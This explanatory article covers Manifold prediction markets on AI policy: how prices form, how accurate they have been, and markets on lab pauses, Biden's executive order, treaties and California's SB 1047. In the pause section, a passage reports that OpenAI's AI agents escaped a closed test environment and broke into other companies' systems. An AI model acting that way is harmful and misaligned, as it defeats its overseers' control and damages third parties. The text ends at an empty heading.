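# Manifold Markets on AI policy: forecasts of pauses, laws and treaties, and what happened

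## How a Manifold market turns bets into a forecast

In a prediction market, people trade shares whose value depends on whether a future event happens. The share price serves as an estimate of the event's probability. Manifold is a website that runs such markets on play money called mana (written Ṁ). Austin Chen and the brothers Stephen and James Grugett founded it in 2021. Any user can write a question, and since 2023 users have written many about AI policy, such as whether the leading companies would pause development, whether a particular bill would become law, and whether governments would agree on limits.

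New accounts start with Ṁ1,000, and mana cannot be converted to cash, according to Manifold's FAQ. For under a year a second currency ran beside it. In May 2024 the blog post Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 5/13/24* (2024) described the company's growth and revenue as unimpressive and explained its way out, a loophole in US gambling law for sweepstakes. Selected markets then gained a twin that ran on "sweepcash", redeemable for cash prizes. The twin shared the original's question, description and comments, as Manifold's *Sweepstakes FAQ* explains, and only US residents who had proved their identity could trade in it. (California's AI safety bill SB 1047 had such a cash version.)

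The scheme ended in early 2025. In a March 2025 letter to Manifold's investors, Stephen Grugett, the chief executive, wrote that few people had used it and that it made the site confusing. Federal regulators had also stopped blocking election and sports betting, which favored established real-money exchanges such as Kalshi. Grugett wrote that Manifold had a team of three, planned to become the leading platform for AI forecasting, and already had many users from OpenAI and Anthropic. Digital Today reported in 2026 that he and Ian Phillips had founded MNX, an exchange for AI-related futures, and had raised $6.4 million. Manifold was still operating in 2026, using only mana.

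### Who settles the question

The person who creates a question normally also settles, or "resolves", it as YES, NO or a percentage in between. Manifold asks creators to publish resolution criteria in advance but lets them use their own judgment, and moderators overturn a result only in exceptional cases. Moderators and staff can also resolve a market N/A, which cancels it and returns everyone's mana.

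That freedom allows some very personal questions. When Austin Chen (2024) announced in *Will I regret leaving Manifold?* that he was leaving the company, the accompanying market was to resolve according to how he felt two years later. Policy questions look more objective, but words like "pause" or "regulate" leave a creator plenty of room for interpretation. Strictly speaking, traders are forecasting what the creator will decide, which is usually the same as forecasting the event.

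### How a bet moves the price

A YES share pays Ṁ1 if the market resolves YES and nothing otherwise. A NO share does the reverse, so one of each is worth Ṁ1 whatever happens. Someone who believes an event is 60% likely expects to profit from buying YES at any price below Ṁ0.60, and buying pushes the price up. This is why people usually read a price of Ṁ0.60 as a 60% probability.

On an ordinary exchange every buyer needs a seller. Most Manifold questions attract too few people for that, so a program called an automated market maker takes the other side. (Traders can also leave limit orders, which are standing offers to bet at a chosen probability, and the site fills those first.) The market maker holds a pool of y YES shares and n NO shares, and it prices every trade so as to keep one quantity constant:

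y^p · n^(1−p)

Manifold's *Guide to Market Types* gives the same rule in words: the weighted geometric mean of the two pools stays fixed, with weights set by the probability that the creator chose at the start. Yes/no markets have worked this way since March 15, 2022, and a user's post, *Manifold should do anything other than throwing away excess shares* (2025), confirms that they still did in October 2025. The price of YES that follows from the rule is

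p·n / (p·n + (1−p)·y)

A new pool holds equal numbers of YES and NO shares, so the opening price is p. If p is 0.5, the price is n / (y + n), and the rule keeps the product y·n constant. *Designing Prediction Markets* derives this simpler version from a single requirement, that the price per share of a very small purchase equal the displayed probability.

Suppose the YES and NO pools each hold 100 shares and p is 0.5. The price is 50% and the product of the two pools is 10,000. A trader then bets Ṁ20 on YES. The market maker turns the Ṁ20 into 20 YES shares and 20 NO shares and adds them to the pools, which now hold 120 each. It then gives the trader YES shares until the product is back at 10,000. With 120 NO shares in the pool, that happens when 10,000 / 120 = 83.3 YES shares remain, so the trader receives 36.7. The new price is 120 / (83.3 + 120), or about 59%.

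So Ṁ20 of play money moved the forecast by nine points. The pools in this example are those of a new market that nobody has topped up, since in the older documentation a creator paid Ṁ100 to open a market and all of it went into the pool. Another Ṁ180 would take the price to 90%. A new user who spent the whole starting balance of Ṁ1,000 on YES at the opening price would take it past 99%. With pools of 1,000 shares each, the Ṁ20 bet would move the price from 50% to only 51%.

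A push like that lasts only if other traders don't reverse it. In *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, Rasooly and Rozzi plan an experiment with random bets on Manifold. They assume the bets will move the price at first, and plan to test whether other traders undo the change. In a busy market, someone has a reason to do so because the mispriced shares are a bargain. In a thin market, one with few traders or little money, the person who would notice may not look for weeks.

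Anyone can make a market more liquid by adding mana to the pool, and p changes when they do. After the trade above, the pools hold 83.3 and 120. If someone adds 100 to each and p stays at 0.5, the price drops from 59% to about 55%, although nobody has changed their mind. Manifold's program instead raises p, here to about 0.545, which keeps the price at 59%.

### Why distant long shots stay overpriced

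The same arithmetic makes the last few percentage points before 0% or 100% expensive to correct. If the price in the pool from the worked trade has fallen to 10%, moving it down to 1% takes Ṁ695 of NO bets, which earn a profit of about Ṁ23 if the event never happens.

A long wait for the payout also discourages traders from correcting a price that is slightly too high. If a market on whether some treaty will exist in two years is priced at 3%, a trader who is sure it won't can buy a hundred NO shares for Ṁ97 and receive Ṁ100 at the end, a return of about 1.5% a year. If the trader allows a 1% chance of being wrong, the expected return falls to about 1% a year. The same mana could be used for dozens of short bets in the meantime. One user, commenting on a change to the site's loans in January 2026, mentioned wanting an edge of at least 4% before investing, and a trader with that threshold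 would not bet against the treaty at 3%.

This matters for AI policy because many of the questions ask whether something drastic will happen by a distant date. When such a question is priced at 3%, the real chance could be 3% or almost zero.

Prices near 100% have the same problem. The forecaster Nuño Sempere's *Forecasting newsletter #6/2025* (2025) describes a Manifold user who noticed that markets on sure things did not rise all the way to 100%, and tried to exploit this with mana, the site's play money, borrowed from other users and from the site itself. The user bet the borrowed mana on Biden, then on Harris, then on Canada's Conservatives. After trying to escape the debt through a wrong resolution of a Canadian election market, the user ended up Ṁ5 million in debt.

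Manifold has tried two remedies for locked-up money, loans and interest. The interest-free loans pay out 1–3% of the value of a trader's positions each day, and the site takes the money back when the position resolves or the trader sells. Someone holding those NO shares can therefore recover much of the stake within months and bet it elsewhere. But for users without a paid subscription, total loans cannot exceed the value of their portfolio net of loans. A trader at that limit must again choose between a slow bet and several quick ones. Subscribers can borrow more, at 0.03% a day, but that compounds to over 11% a year, which is too high for financing a position that earns 1.5%.

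Paying interest on positions would address the problem more directly. *Problems with Manifold's Loan System* gives the example of a fair bet of Ṁ100 on a coin flip by a trader who values mana 1% less for each day of delay. The bet is worth −6.6 mana to that trader with loans and −0.07 with 1% interest paid daily, which is close to the zero a fair bet should be worth. Faster loans narrow the gap but cannot close it unless they return the whole stake immediately.

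Manifold briefly paid interest at 5% a year, which would have lifted the NO bet's return to roughly 6.5%. An update to Manifold's *New financial system* (2026), the January post that announced a new loan system, withdrew the payments. Users had been creating fake markets to collect them, and the company thought the same mana would attract more people if spent in other ways. Loans remain, but they only partly fix the weak incentive to correct the price of a distant long shot.

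### How accurate the prices have been

Two common measures of forecast quality are calibration and the Brier score. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often events happen. If prices are well calibrated, about 70% of events priced at 70% happen. The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

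A forecaster can be well calibrated and still have a worse Brier score than a less calibrated one, because calibration alone doesn't show whether a forecaster can tell likely events from unlikely ones. If a parliament considers ten bills and passes seven, a forecaster who gave every bill 70% is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.21. Suppose a second forecaster gave 90% to the seven that passed and 20% to the three that failed. Their calibration is slightly off, since all of the "90%" bills passed and none of the "20%" bills did, but their Brier score is much better, at 0.019.

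On March 7, 2026, Manifold's *Calibration* page listed a Brier score of 0.173 for the site, compared with 0.174 the previous December. Every hour, the calculation samples 2% of past trades, about 91,000 in all, from resolved yes/no questions with at least 15 traders. Counting by trades may understate accuracy, because a foolish bet counts even if someone reverses it a minute later. The 15-trader minimum may overstate accuracy, because it leaves out the markets with the fewest traders. The December page described any score between 0.1 and 0.2 as very good, which is generous, because if 36% of questions resolve YES, roughly the rate across the site, answering 36% every time scores 0.23.

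Comparing sites fairly requires the same questions on each. An early attempt, *Predictive Performance on Metaculus vs. Manifold Markets*, compared 64 questions that appeared on both Manifold and Metaculus, a forecasting site without betting. Metaculus scored 0.084 and Manifold 0.107, though the questions were not chosen at random. The website Brier.fyi is a larger effort. In *Calibration City*, its creator, wasabipesto, matched 931 markets across Manifold, Metaculus, Kalshi and the crypto-based exchange Polymarket, and scored them against each other. Kalshi led overall by a few percent, but no site won on every topic.

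Manifold got a D. Sempere objected that although the site did worse than others on questions they shared, its prices remained calibrated and it has far more questions. The objection seems right as far as it goes, since someone who wants odds on an obscure amendment may find them nowhere else. But those odds may not be good, because obscure questions also get little trading. The grade doesn't look like a rival's malice, since the project had taken $3,500 from Manifold's own community fund, and Chen, who admitted to being "slightly peeved" by the ranking, gave it another $5,000.

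*Are Manifold prediction markets well-calibrated?* (Expertium, 2026) gives the most detailed separate figures for AI and politics. Expertium downloaded the site's resolved yes/no markets and compared their prices at three moments with the results. The table uses a "skill score", 1 − Brier / (b(1 − b)), where b is the share of a topic's markets that resolved YES. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than forecasting b for every market in the topic.

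| Topic tag on Manifold | Markets | Resolved YES | Skill 3 days after opening | Skill at midpoint | Skill 3 days before resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| us-politics | 6,146 | 35.6% | 0.253 | 0.382 | 0.671 |
| openai | 1,314 | 33.6% | 0.230 | 0.402 | 0.683 |
| ai | 4,215 | 31.8% | 0.165 | 0.312 | 0.637 |
| 118th-congress | 298 | 30.9% | 0.153 | 0.243 | 0.586 |
| ai-safety | 464 | 24.4% | 0.109 | 0.275 | 0.656 |

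Early prices on AI safety questions were only slightly more accurate than guessing 24% on every question, though nobody could have known at the time to choose that number. By the last days, they were as accurate as prices on politics questions, but much of the relevant news is usually known by then.

Expertium also found that prices three days after opening were about 8 percentage points too high on average, and that the gap shrank to 1 point near resolution. This has simpler explanations than the neglected long shots described above. Young markets cluster around 50%, but only about 36% resolve YES, so markets with few trades will be priced too high on average. Over 6,000 markets on New Year's resolutions, 16% of which came true, account for some of the rest.

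A commenter also found a flaw in the study, which Expertium conceded, saying the post would go back to draft. The study excluded every market that resolved within a week or had fewer than three traders, which nobody could have known when the early prices formed. A question like "will this happen by December?" can resolve YES in its first week but rarely NO, so the filter probably removed too many YES results and exaggerated the bias.

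With that caveat, two of the other findings bear directly on policy questions. Most of the gain in accuracy came with the first Ṁ1,000 or so of trading, and accuracy did not improve further beyond Ṁ10,000. For markets that took a year or more to resolve, the price a few days after opening carried essentially no information beyond the base rate, which is how often such questions resolve YES.

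## The 2023 call for a pause, later pauses and treaties

On March 22, 2023, the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter titled *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). FLI asked every AI lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model at the time, for at least six months. It wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all the key developers. If they could not arrange it quickly, FLI wanted governments to impose a moratorium. It proposed that labs and outside experts use the six months to write shared safety rules. More than 30,000 people signed the letter.

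FLI wanted to pause only the largest training runs. It explained in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023) that most AI research could continue, as could the use of products already on the market. Nobody had defined "more powerful than GPT-4", so FLI suggested that the threshold could be an amount of computation.

### Slowing research or delaying a release

One Manifold market, with a closing date of September 28, 2023, was on whether the letter would result in "a successful 6+ month pause of training powerful AIs". No stored copy of its page seems to survive, so its prices are apparently lost. FLI itself wrote in *Our Pause Letter, Six Months Later* that "a pause never materialized" and that the race between companies had, if anything, intensified.

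Robert Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, had set a condition that was much easier to meet. His market, *Will OpenAI or DeepMind make a public announcement...*, would resolve YES if either company publicly said, before the end of June 2023, that it intended to slow down or delay some of its AI research so that safety work could catch up. Judging from its early comments, the market is older than the letter. On it, 101 traders bet Ṁ14,000.

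Several traders thought the market should already have resolved YES. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said that the company held finished models for months to check that they were safe. Others replied that a company can delay a release without slowing its research, and that Wiblin had asked about research. One trader suggested that Wiblin either resolve the market YES or define "slow down". Another took OpenAI's refusal to comment on FLI's letter as a sign that it had no plans to slow down. Wiblin eventually asked whether anyone knew of a statement that would count, and resolved the market NO on August 25.

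That seems right given the wording. But for a trader in early 2023, the chance of YES depended heavily on how Wiblin would read one phrase, because OpenAI was already doing one of the two things the phrase could mean.

### Barnett's market and Biden's executive order

Matthew Barnett, an AI forecaster, defined his terms more carefully. He based *Will the US government commit to legal restrictions on large AI training...* on the letter's fallback demand, a government moratorium, and set a deadline of the end of 2024. The market attracted 80 traders and Ṁ22,000. The surviving copy dates from after the market resolved and shows no earlier price, though one commenter put the chance at 15–20%.

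In October 2023, about seven months after the letter, President Biden signed an executive order on AI. Section 4.2 of the order covered large training runs, and the creator of another Manifold market, *Will the compute cluster reporting requirements in Section 4.2...*, copied its text onto the page. It can be checked against Barnett's four criteria:

1. The commitment had to be an executive order, a federal law or a binding decision by a federal agency. Biden's was an executive order.
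2. It had to define a "sufficiently large" training run with a specific threshold. The order used 10^26 computing operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.
3. It had to have a start date, though not an end date. The order gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to begin requiring compliance, which is probably close enough.
4. It had to restrict large training runs, for example by requiring a permit for each one, or by penalizing companies that trained without meeting safety or governance requirements. The order required companies to report their training plans, their security measures and the results of their safety tests.

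The order fails on the last point because a company that filed its reports could train a model of any size without permission. Someone holding YES shares might have argued that reporting is itself a "governance requirement", and that a company training in secret would violate it. But that stretches the text, because Barnett's criterion requires restrictions on the runs, and he calls the whole thing a moratorium in his explanatory notes. The market resolved NO on January 6, a few days after the deadline.

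The market would probably have resolved YES if the order had required approval for runs above the same threshold, so the NO was a fairly near miss. Someone who bet YES in April 2023 because they expected the US government to soon write a rule about very large training runs was right about the rule but still lost their mana.

President Trump revoked Biden's AI order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, according to the law firm Wiley's *President Trump Revokes Biden Administration's AI EO* (2025). No Manifold market on the signing or the revocation has turned up, but other sites had questions on repeal. In *Will the Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development...* (2024), Metaculus forecasters gave an 89% chance that the order would be repealed or substantially amended by November 2028. On Kalshi, people traded $38,220 on *Will Trump take down or change Biden's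 AI order in his first 100 days?* (2024), which opened just after the election and resolved Yes.

Manifold did have a market on whether courts would reject the order's reporting rules. It stood at 11% on December 17, 2024, with seven traders. Five weeks later, Trump removed the rules. The low probability was no reason to expect the rules to survive, since the courts were only one threat to them and, after the election, not the main one.

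Two conditional markets from the same period also had problems. *If Harris is elected, will there be an executive order or legislation...*, which covered AI measures up to the 2026 midterms, resolved N/A the day after the election. Its cash version had attracted one trader. *If Trump is elected, will the shutdown of the US AI Safety Institute...*, which required an announcement during 2025, was much busier, with 65 traders and Ṁ43,000. The Trump administration kept the institute, a government body that tests advanced models, but removed "safety" from its name. A moderator called this a restructuring and resolved the market NO. One trader objected that the new body was arguably no longer about safety, and that a moderator should not settle a subjective question in the creator's absence.

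The US did restrict AI models in 2026, but at a different stage from the one Barnett had asked about. The measures limited access to finished models and left companies free to train new ones. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Anthropic had suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had delayed the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials assessed its capabilities. These restrictions are closer to the subject of *Will the US regulate AI development by end of 2025?*, a market on making it illegal to publish dangerous models, which had resolved NO about half a year earlier. In February 2026, the same page listed a separate market, at 49%, on whether the US would require a license to develop frontier models by 2028.

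### The statement that leaked

In the busiest episode of 2023, some traders bet on an event they had helped to arrange. On May 20 a user called Quinesweeper opened three markets on whether another well-recognized letter or statement on AI risk would appear by the end of May, June or July. Quinesweeper already knew that one was coming. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit, was collecting signatures from leading figures, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, for a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

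Manifold's newsletter later described the trading in *Manifold Predicted the AI Extinction Statement and CAIS Wanted it Deleted*. Traders with no reason to expect a statement quickly pushed the May market from 50% to about 10%. Then Firstuserhere, a well-known user, began buying YES in bets of around Ṁ300 (about $3), and others kept pushing the price back down. When Quinesweeper also bought YES, some people suspected a plan to resolve the market dishonestly, and Manifold's staff promised to correct any false result.

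CAIS privately asked Quinesweeper to delete the market because it wanted time to add signatories and prepare for the press. It had reason to worry, since FLI's embargoed letter had reached social media early in March and pranksters had added false names to it. Quinesweeper sold the YES shares, unlisted the market and asked Manifold to take it down. Manifold replied that it had no policy of deleting markets to protect secrets. Quinesweeper then hid some comments and changed username. These steps made people more curious.

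By then more insiders were buying. A user called Hyperion had seen the text, signatures and release date, and had told two others on May 23. All three bet heavily on YES. They also filled the comments with jokes, and some users came to believe the jokes were the only reason the price was high.

The price hovered around 50% for days. A few YES buyers had agreed not to bid above 55%, so that they could keep buying cheaply. A YES share bought at 55% and held to the end earns a profit of 82%, while one bought at 92% earns about 9%. Insider trading eventually moves the price toward the truth, which is why people often defend it. But someone who knows the answer makes more money by moving the price slowly, and these traders had enough control over the market to do that.

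The site's top trader, Jack, nearly worked it out. He was 95% sure that somebody had inside information. Firstuserhere would pay up to 90% in the June and July markets but, until the last few days, only 30–40% in the May market, so Jack inferred that the date was still uncertain. The day before the release, he put the May market at 55%, and he lost a sizable sum on his NO bets there.

On May 30 the writer Katja Grace, who had signed the statement and heard a rumor about what time it would be released, stayed up refreshing the web page. She waited until the statement was public to bet, then moved the market from 59% to 92% at 10:06 a.m. British time. CAIS announced the statement on Twitter 24 minutes later.

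Shortly before publication the price was 59%, even though several traders knew the statement was about to come out. Outsiders could still learn a good deal from the market. A jump from 10% to 50% with no public news was a strong hint that a statement was coming, and the identity of the buyers was a stronger one. Hyperion later said that some of them visibly worked in AI, while most of the people betting NO didn't. The question's existence was also a hint, because an insider had written it. Dan Hendrycks, the director of CAIS, thought the market made people better informed about whether a statement was coming but worse informed overall, because a botched launch would have weakened the statement.

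Inside information is available only when a few people have already decided something, as can happen with an executive order or a company's announcement. There is no sign that anyone on Manifold had inside information about a coming pause, probably because there was no pause to know about until 2026.

### A pause by a leading lab

The clearest later test was a mirrored question, which copies another site's question and takes its result. *Will OpenAI, DeepMind, or Anthropic announce a pause on large training runs...* would resolve YES if one of the three labs announced, before 2026, a pause of any length on all its training runs above some size, citing safety.

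Manifold had the question at 12% in an undated stored copy of the page, which seems to come from late 2024 because it shows questions expiring that December as still open. By February 23, 2025, the price was 4%, with 59 traders. Forecasters on the original question, *Will OpenAI, Google DeepMind, or Anthropic announce that they are pausing all training runs...* (2024), were at 2.5% around the middle of 2025 and at 0.1% on November 2. The stored copies all predate the resolution, but no such announcement came in the remaining weeks.

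Related questions ended the same way. In *Will the listed AI companies/labs pause any of their models*, jleibowich and will_aldred (2023) asked on Metaculus whether Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind would pause a model before 2025 because they had detected dangerous capabilities. The answer was No for all three. Another mirrored question, *Will three or more Frontier AI Labs issue a joint statement...*, was about whether the labs would jointly commit to constraining their systems' capabilities before 2026. On May 25, 2025, it stood at 16% on Manifold, with only eight traders. On December 16, with two weeks left, it was still at 2% there, although Metaculus had been at 0.5% six weeks before. This is a small example of the usual tendency to overestimate unlikely events. The question resolved No on Metaculus.

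In hindsight, a forecast of 1% on each of these questions would have been more accurate than every Manifold price given here. That proves little about the true odds, because even if the chance of a pause had been 10% every year, there would have been a 73% chance of three years without one.

Pausing AI development became a practical question in the summer of 2026, through a series of events listed in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. On June 4 Anthropic became the first leading lab to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause. On July 21 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a closed test environment and broken into at least two other companies' systems, and Altman said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause its own model training. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies then signed "Pacing the Frontier", a petition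 asking the US government to support an international framework that could slow development.

Whether OpenAI's pause counts as a pause depends on which market one holds:

| Question | What has to happen | Is a delayed release enough? | Is one lab's own training halt enough? | Last stored price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirrored question, before 2026 | One of three labs announces a halt to all runs above some size, citing safety | No | Yes, for any length of time | 4% (February 23, 2025) |
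| Kalshi, before 2027 | One of four labs pauses any research, training or development for safety reasons | Unclear | Yes | 13% (June 8, 2026) |
| Manifold, large tech companies, before 2027 | A company above a size limit announces a pause or a meaningful limit, citing safety | Yes | Yes | 25% (May 9, 2026) |
| Manifold, month-long pause in 2026 | Frontier companies agree not to advance capabilities for at least a month | No | No | Not shown |

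Kalshi's contract, *Will any of the major AI companies pause research for safety reasons before 2027?*, has the loosest wording about training. The 13% comes from a copy on Solflare, a crypto wallet that lists the contract, and dates from six weeks before OpenAI's disclosure. Taken literally, the contract's wording, "any" training paused "for safety reasons", seems to cover what Altman described. A trader who bet No could argue that OpenAI was responding to a security breach, or that The New York Times, which the rules name as the source, had not explicitly reported a safety pause. The contract's result is not yet known.

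*Will a major tech company publicly pause or limit AI development...* counts delayed product releases, which Wiblin's traders had rejected. But it applies only to companies with a market capitalization above $100 billion or annual revenue above $50 billion, and market capitalization is an awkward test for a private company, as OpenAI still was that spring. Only three traders took part, betting Ṁ120 in total, which is too little to make its 25% much of a forecast.

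The month-long pause is one of many events in *What will happen in 2026 related to AI?*, a market with 248 traders as of June 16, 2026. Its creator, mr_mino, required an agreement between companies, so OpenAI's decision about its own training does not qualify. This is the closest of the four to what the employees asked for. They wrote that competitive pressure prevents any lab from slowing down alone, and if they are right, a lasting pause depends on governments.

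### Treaties

Governments have reached several agreements on AI, but most treaty markets exclude them. The US and China signed the Bletchley Declaration at a British summit in November 2023, as Sim reported in *AI deal shows China and US can work together on tech regulation*. In late 2024 Biden and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed that only a human could launch a nuclear strike, according to Perry World House's *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*. Neither agreement would qualify under mr_mino's 2026 market, which also has an answer for an international treaty centered on AI. The treaty must have at least three signatory countries and legal force, and mr_mino has said that declarations like Bletchley don't count.

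But one agreement would probably have met his test. On September 5, 2024, the Council of Europe, which is separate from the European Union, opened a convention on AI and human rights for signature. GZERO Media reported that the Council billed it as the first legally binding international treaty on AI, and that the US, the UK, Israel, the Vatican and the EU had signed. No Manifold market on the convention has turned up. The convention still matters for pricing the other treaty markets, because traders who think of an AI treaty as a ban on large training runs will put the chance near zero unless they read mr_mino's definition and notice that a treaty that probably fits it was signed recently.

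Requiring China to join makes a Yes resolution much harder. The Metaculus question *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty...* (2024) requires a treaty that controls or monitors AI development. The 2025 version resolved No. In July 2025, forecasters gave a 19% chance for 2030, 30% for 2035 and 40% for 2040.

Manifold's own questions about the US and China have drawn few traders. *Will China and the US become AI partners in 2026?* stood at 16% on May 9, 2026, with 18 traders. It would resolve YES if the US lifted its export controls on advanced chips or if major entities from the two countries agreed to build a frontier model together. Either might well speed AI up. On the same date, *US-China Track 1 AI dialogue commits to shared AI safety benchmark by '27?* had no traders, so its 25% was just the probability its creator set at the start.

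The question closest to FLI's original demand is *Will there be an international moratorium on frontier AGI development by EOY 2033?* AGI (artificial general intelligence) usually means AI that matches people at almost any mental task. The question resolves YES only if there is a binding halt or cap on frontier systems, enforced through measures such as chip controls or inspections. The US, China, the EU and the UK must all adopt it, or a smaller coalition must commit to enforcing it against everyone else, with credible threats of escalation.

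On March 25, 2026, nine traders had this at 23%. That looks high next to the Metaculus figures, since a treaty that only monitored AI would be enough on Metaculus. The coalition route, which doesn't need China, explains part of the difference. The long wait may explain more, because a trader who thought the real chance was 10% could buy NO at 77% and expect to earn about 2% a year until 2034. The price predates Anthropic's June call and the employees' petition.

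## California's SB 1047 and the law that followed it

SB 1047, a bill by California state senator Scott Wiener, covered companies that spent at least $100 million training an AI model or $10 million modifying one, as Andrews reported in *California awaits fate of legislature-approved AI safety bill*. These companies would have had to write and follow a safety plan and test their models for dangerous capabilities, which according to Fortune (2024) included building weapons of mass destruction and attacking critical infrastructure. A company that failed to take reasonable care could have been liable if its model caused a catastrophe.

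Wiener introduced the bill on February 7, 2024, and the state Senate passed it 32–1 on May 21, according to a legal summary by Maria Bustamante. He weakened it on August 15 after industry objections. The Assembly passed the new version 48–16 on August 28, and the Senate then approved it 30–9. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, one day before his deadline.

### Mowshowitz's market

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, announced the Manifold market *Will California AI regulation bill SB 1047 become law this session?* in his February post *On the Proposed California SB 1047*. The market would resolve YES if the bill became law in substantively similar form. A different bill on the same subject would not count, and neither would a version so gutted that it did essentially nothing.

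The August amendments could have made that condition a problem. They removed a planned state agency and the penalty for perjury, and required developers to take "reasonable care" instead of giving "reasonable assurance" that their models were safe. Some supporters thought this ruined the bill. Traders could read the view of Mowshowitz, the market's creator, in *AI #78*, an August issue of the newsletter, where he wrote that the weaker bill was still highly useful and more likely to pass. He added that the outcome now depended on Newsom, since California's legislature never overrides a veto.

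The market ran in both mana and sweepcash, the site's short-lived cash currency. The sweepcash version had 103 traders and a volume of 5,994. The mana version was much bigger. Its most successful trader made about Ṁ54,000, more than the total bet on Wiblin's and Barnett's markets, and its top five made Ṁ175,000 combined. (One stored copy labels these profits as sweepcash, but they must be in mana because they are many times the sweepcash version's total volume.) Both versions resolved NO on the day of the veto.

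### The price in September 2024

No price seems to survive from the bill's months in the legislature. Once the bill was before Newsom, Manifold's traders put the chance of a veto at about 50%. Mowshowitz noted after the veto that on September 17 the price for the bill becoming law fell from 46% to 20% on Polymarket, where people bet real money. Newsom had spoken about the bill that day. *California's AI Safety Bill faces political obstacles* (2024), a briefing published the next morning, reported that he had not made up his mind. He had also warned of a "chilling effect" on the industry, and bettors evidently gave that warning more weight.

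The best record of Manifold's own prices is a copy of its market *Which action will Governor Newsom take regarding SB 1047?* stored on September 20. It showed a 17% chance that he would sign the bill, 77% that he would veto it and 6% that he would do neither. A California bill becomes law if the governor takes no action by the deadline, so the implied chance of SB 1047 becoming law was 23% (17% + 6%). The same page listed Mowshowitz's market at 26% and a mirrored Metaculus question at 23%.

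| Date in 2024 | Market | Chance of becoming law | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the bill reached Newsom | Manifold | About 50% | 0.250 |
| September 17, before the fall | Polymarket | 46% | 0.212 |
| September 17, after the fall | Polymarket | 20% | 0.040 |
| September 20 | Mowshowitz's market | 26% | 0.068 |
| September 20 | Three-way market, two answers added | 23% | 0.053 |
| September 20 | Mirrored Metaculus question | 23% | 0.053 |

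The two 23% figures match partly by accident. Under its criteria, the mirrored question, Manifold's *Will California Senate Bill 1047*, would resolve YES only if Newsom signed the bill. If he let the deadline pass, SB 1047 would become law but the question would still resolve NO. Its price should therefore have been close to 17%, the price of "Sign" in the three-way market. A trader could have bought NO on the mirrored question for Ṁ77 and YES on "Sign" for Ṁ17, and would have received Ṁ100 for the pair within two weeks whatever Newsom did. Perhaps people expected Metaculus to be lenient, since the question's title says "enacted". Or perhaps nobody bothered to make the trade, as the two markets had 28 and 35 traders when last stored and even a modest bet would have closed the gap.

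The original Metaculus question, *Will California Senate Bill 1047*, also resolved No. The mirror's 23% came from traders on Manifold and is weak evidence of what Metaculus forecasters believed.

A single veto is weak evidence that the later prices were better than the earlier ones, despite their much better Brier scores. The veto was 74% likely if the 26% price was right and 50% likely if the earlier price was right, so it favors the later price by a factor of only about 1.5. It favors Polymarket's 20% over Manifold's 26% by a factor of only 1.08. Polymarket's contract had 519 traders and a volume of $554,000, according to Struct, a site that displays its trades. For this bill, Polymarket's real-money prices and Manifold's play-money prices were similar both before and after Newsom spoke.

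### A base rate of 15%

While the price was near 50%, one skeptic asked the largest holders of NO shares why they thought a veto was so likely. The skeptic said that Newsom vetoes only about 15% of the bills that reach him, and that SB 1047 didn't seem very controversial among California's politicians.

One of the large holders answered that half was far too low and put the figure at about 80%. The holder argued that Newsom had little to gain by signing and would not want to anger the big technology companies or Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the US House, who represents San Francisco. In August Pelosi had called the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed". Another participant believed she had never before opposed a state bill written by a California Democrat. The bill was also not uncontroversial, since seven Democrats had voted against it and many more had not voted, which can be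 a polite way to vote no.

The skeptic asked why legislators had been willing to defy Pelosi if Newsom wasn't. The reply was that Newsom wanted to be president, so he needed national donors and party leaders more than a state legislator did, and that he alone would take the blame if he signed. Astral Codex Ten later reported, citing anonymous supporters of the bill, that Ron Conway, an investor who lobbied against it, had given $200,000 to help Newsom survive a recall election in 2021. But Californians favored the bill by 62% to 25% in a poll whose wording supporters and opponents had worked out together.

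To raise the chance of a veto from the 15% base rate to 50%, this bill's special features would have to be 5.7 times as common among bills Newsom vetoes as among bills he signs. To raise it to 80%, they would have to be about 23 times as common. Nobody could check either figure, because there was no earlier set of bills that Pelosi had denounced. The NO holders were probably right to discard most of the base rate, which consists largely of bills that no national politician has heard of. A forecaster who used only the base rate would have given the bill an 85% chance and scored 0.72. But the argument about Newsom's incentives could justify a 60% chance of a veto about as easily as an 80% chance.

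Another large NO holder put the chance of a veto at around 60% and described the position as largely an emotional hedge. Without that motive, the holder would have bet much less, but still on NO.

### What hedging does to a price

An emotional hedge is a bet on the outcome the bettor doesn't want. Someone who hopes a bill will pass buys NO, and then gets either the law or some mana as consolation. Like an insurance customer, this person may accept a bad price.

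Suppose a hedger thinks a veto is 60% likely and values mana 1.5 times as much if it happens. The hedger's effective odds are then 0.9 (0.6 × 1.5) to 0.4, so buying NO seems worthwhile up to about Ṁ0.69 a share rather than Ṁ0.60. If nobody bets the other way, the price implies a 69% chance of a veto, even though the only bettor thinks the chance is 60%.

Other traders may not fully correct the effect of hedging on the price if most of them have the same hopes, because their hedges all push it in one direction. This could well have happened here, since many Manifold users worry about AI. Some supporters will also have bet on the bill out of optimism, which pushes the price the other way.

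The prices show no sign that hedging mattered much. Manifold put the chance of a veto at about 50%, which was below even the hedger's own estimate, so the hedging bets moved the price toward that estimate. Polymarket's bettors had less reason to hedge for consolation because they were using real money, and their 46% implied a 54% chance of a veto, slightly higher than Manifold's.

### The last day, and what was obvious

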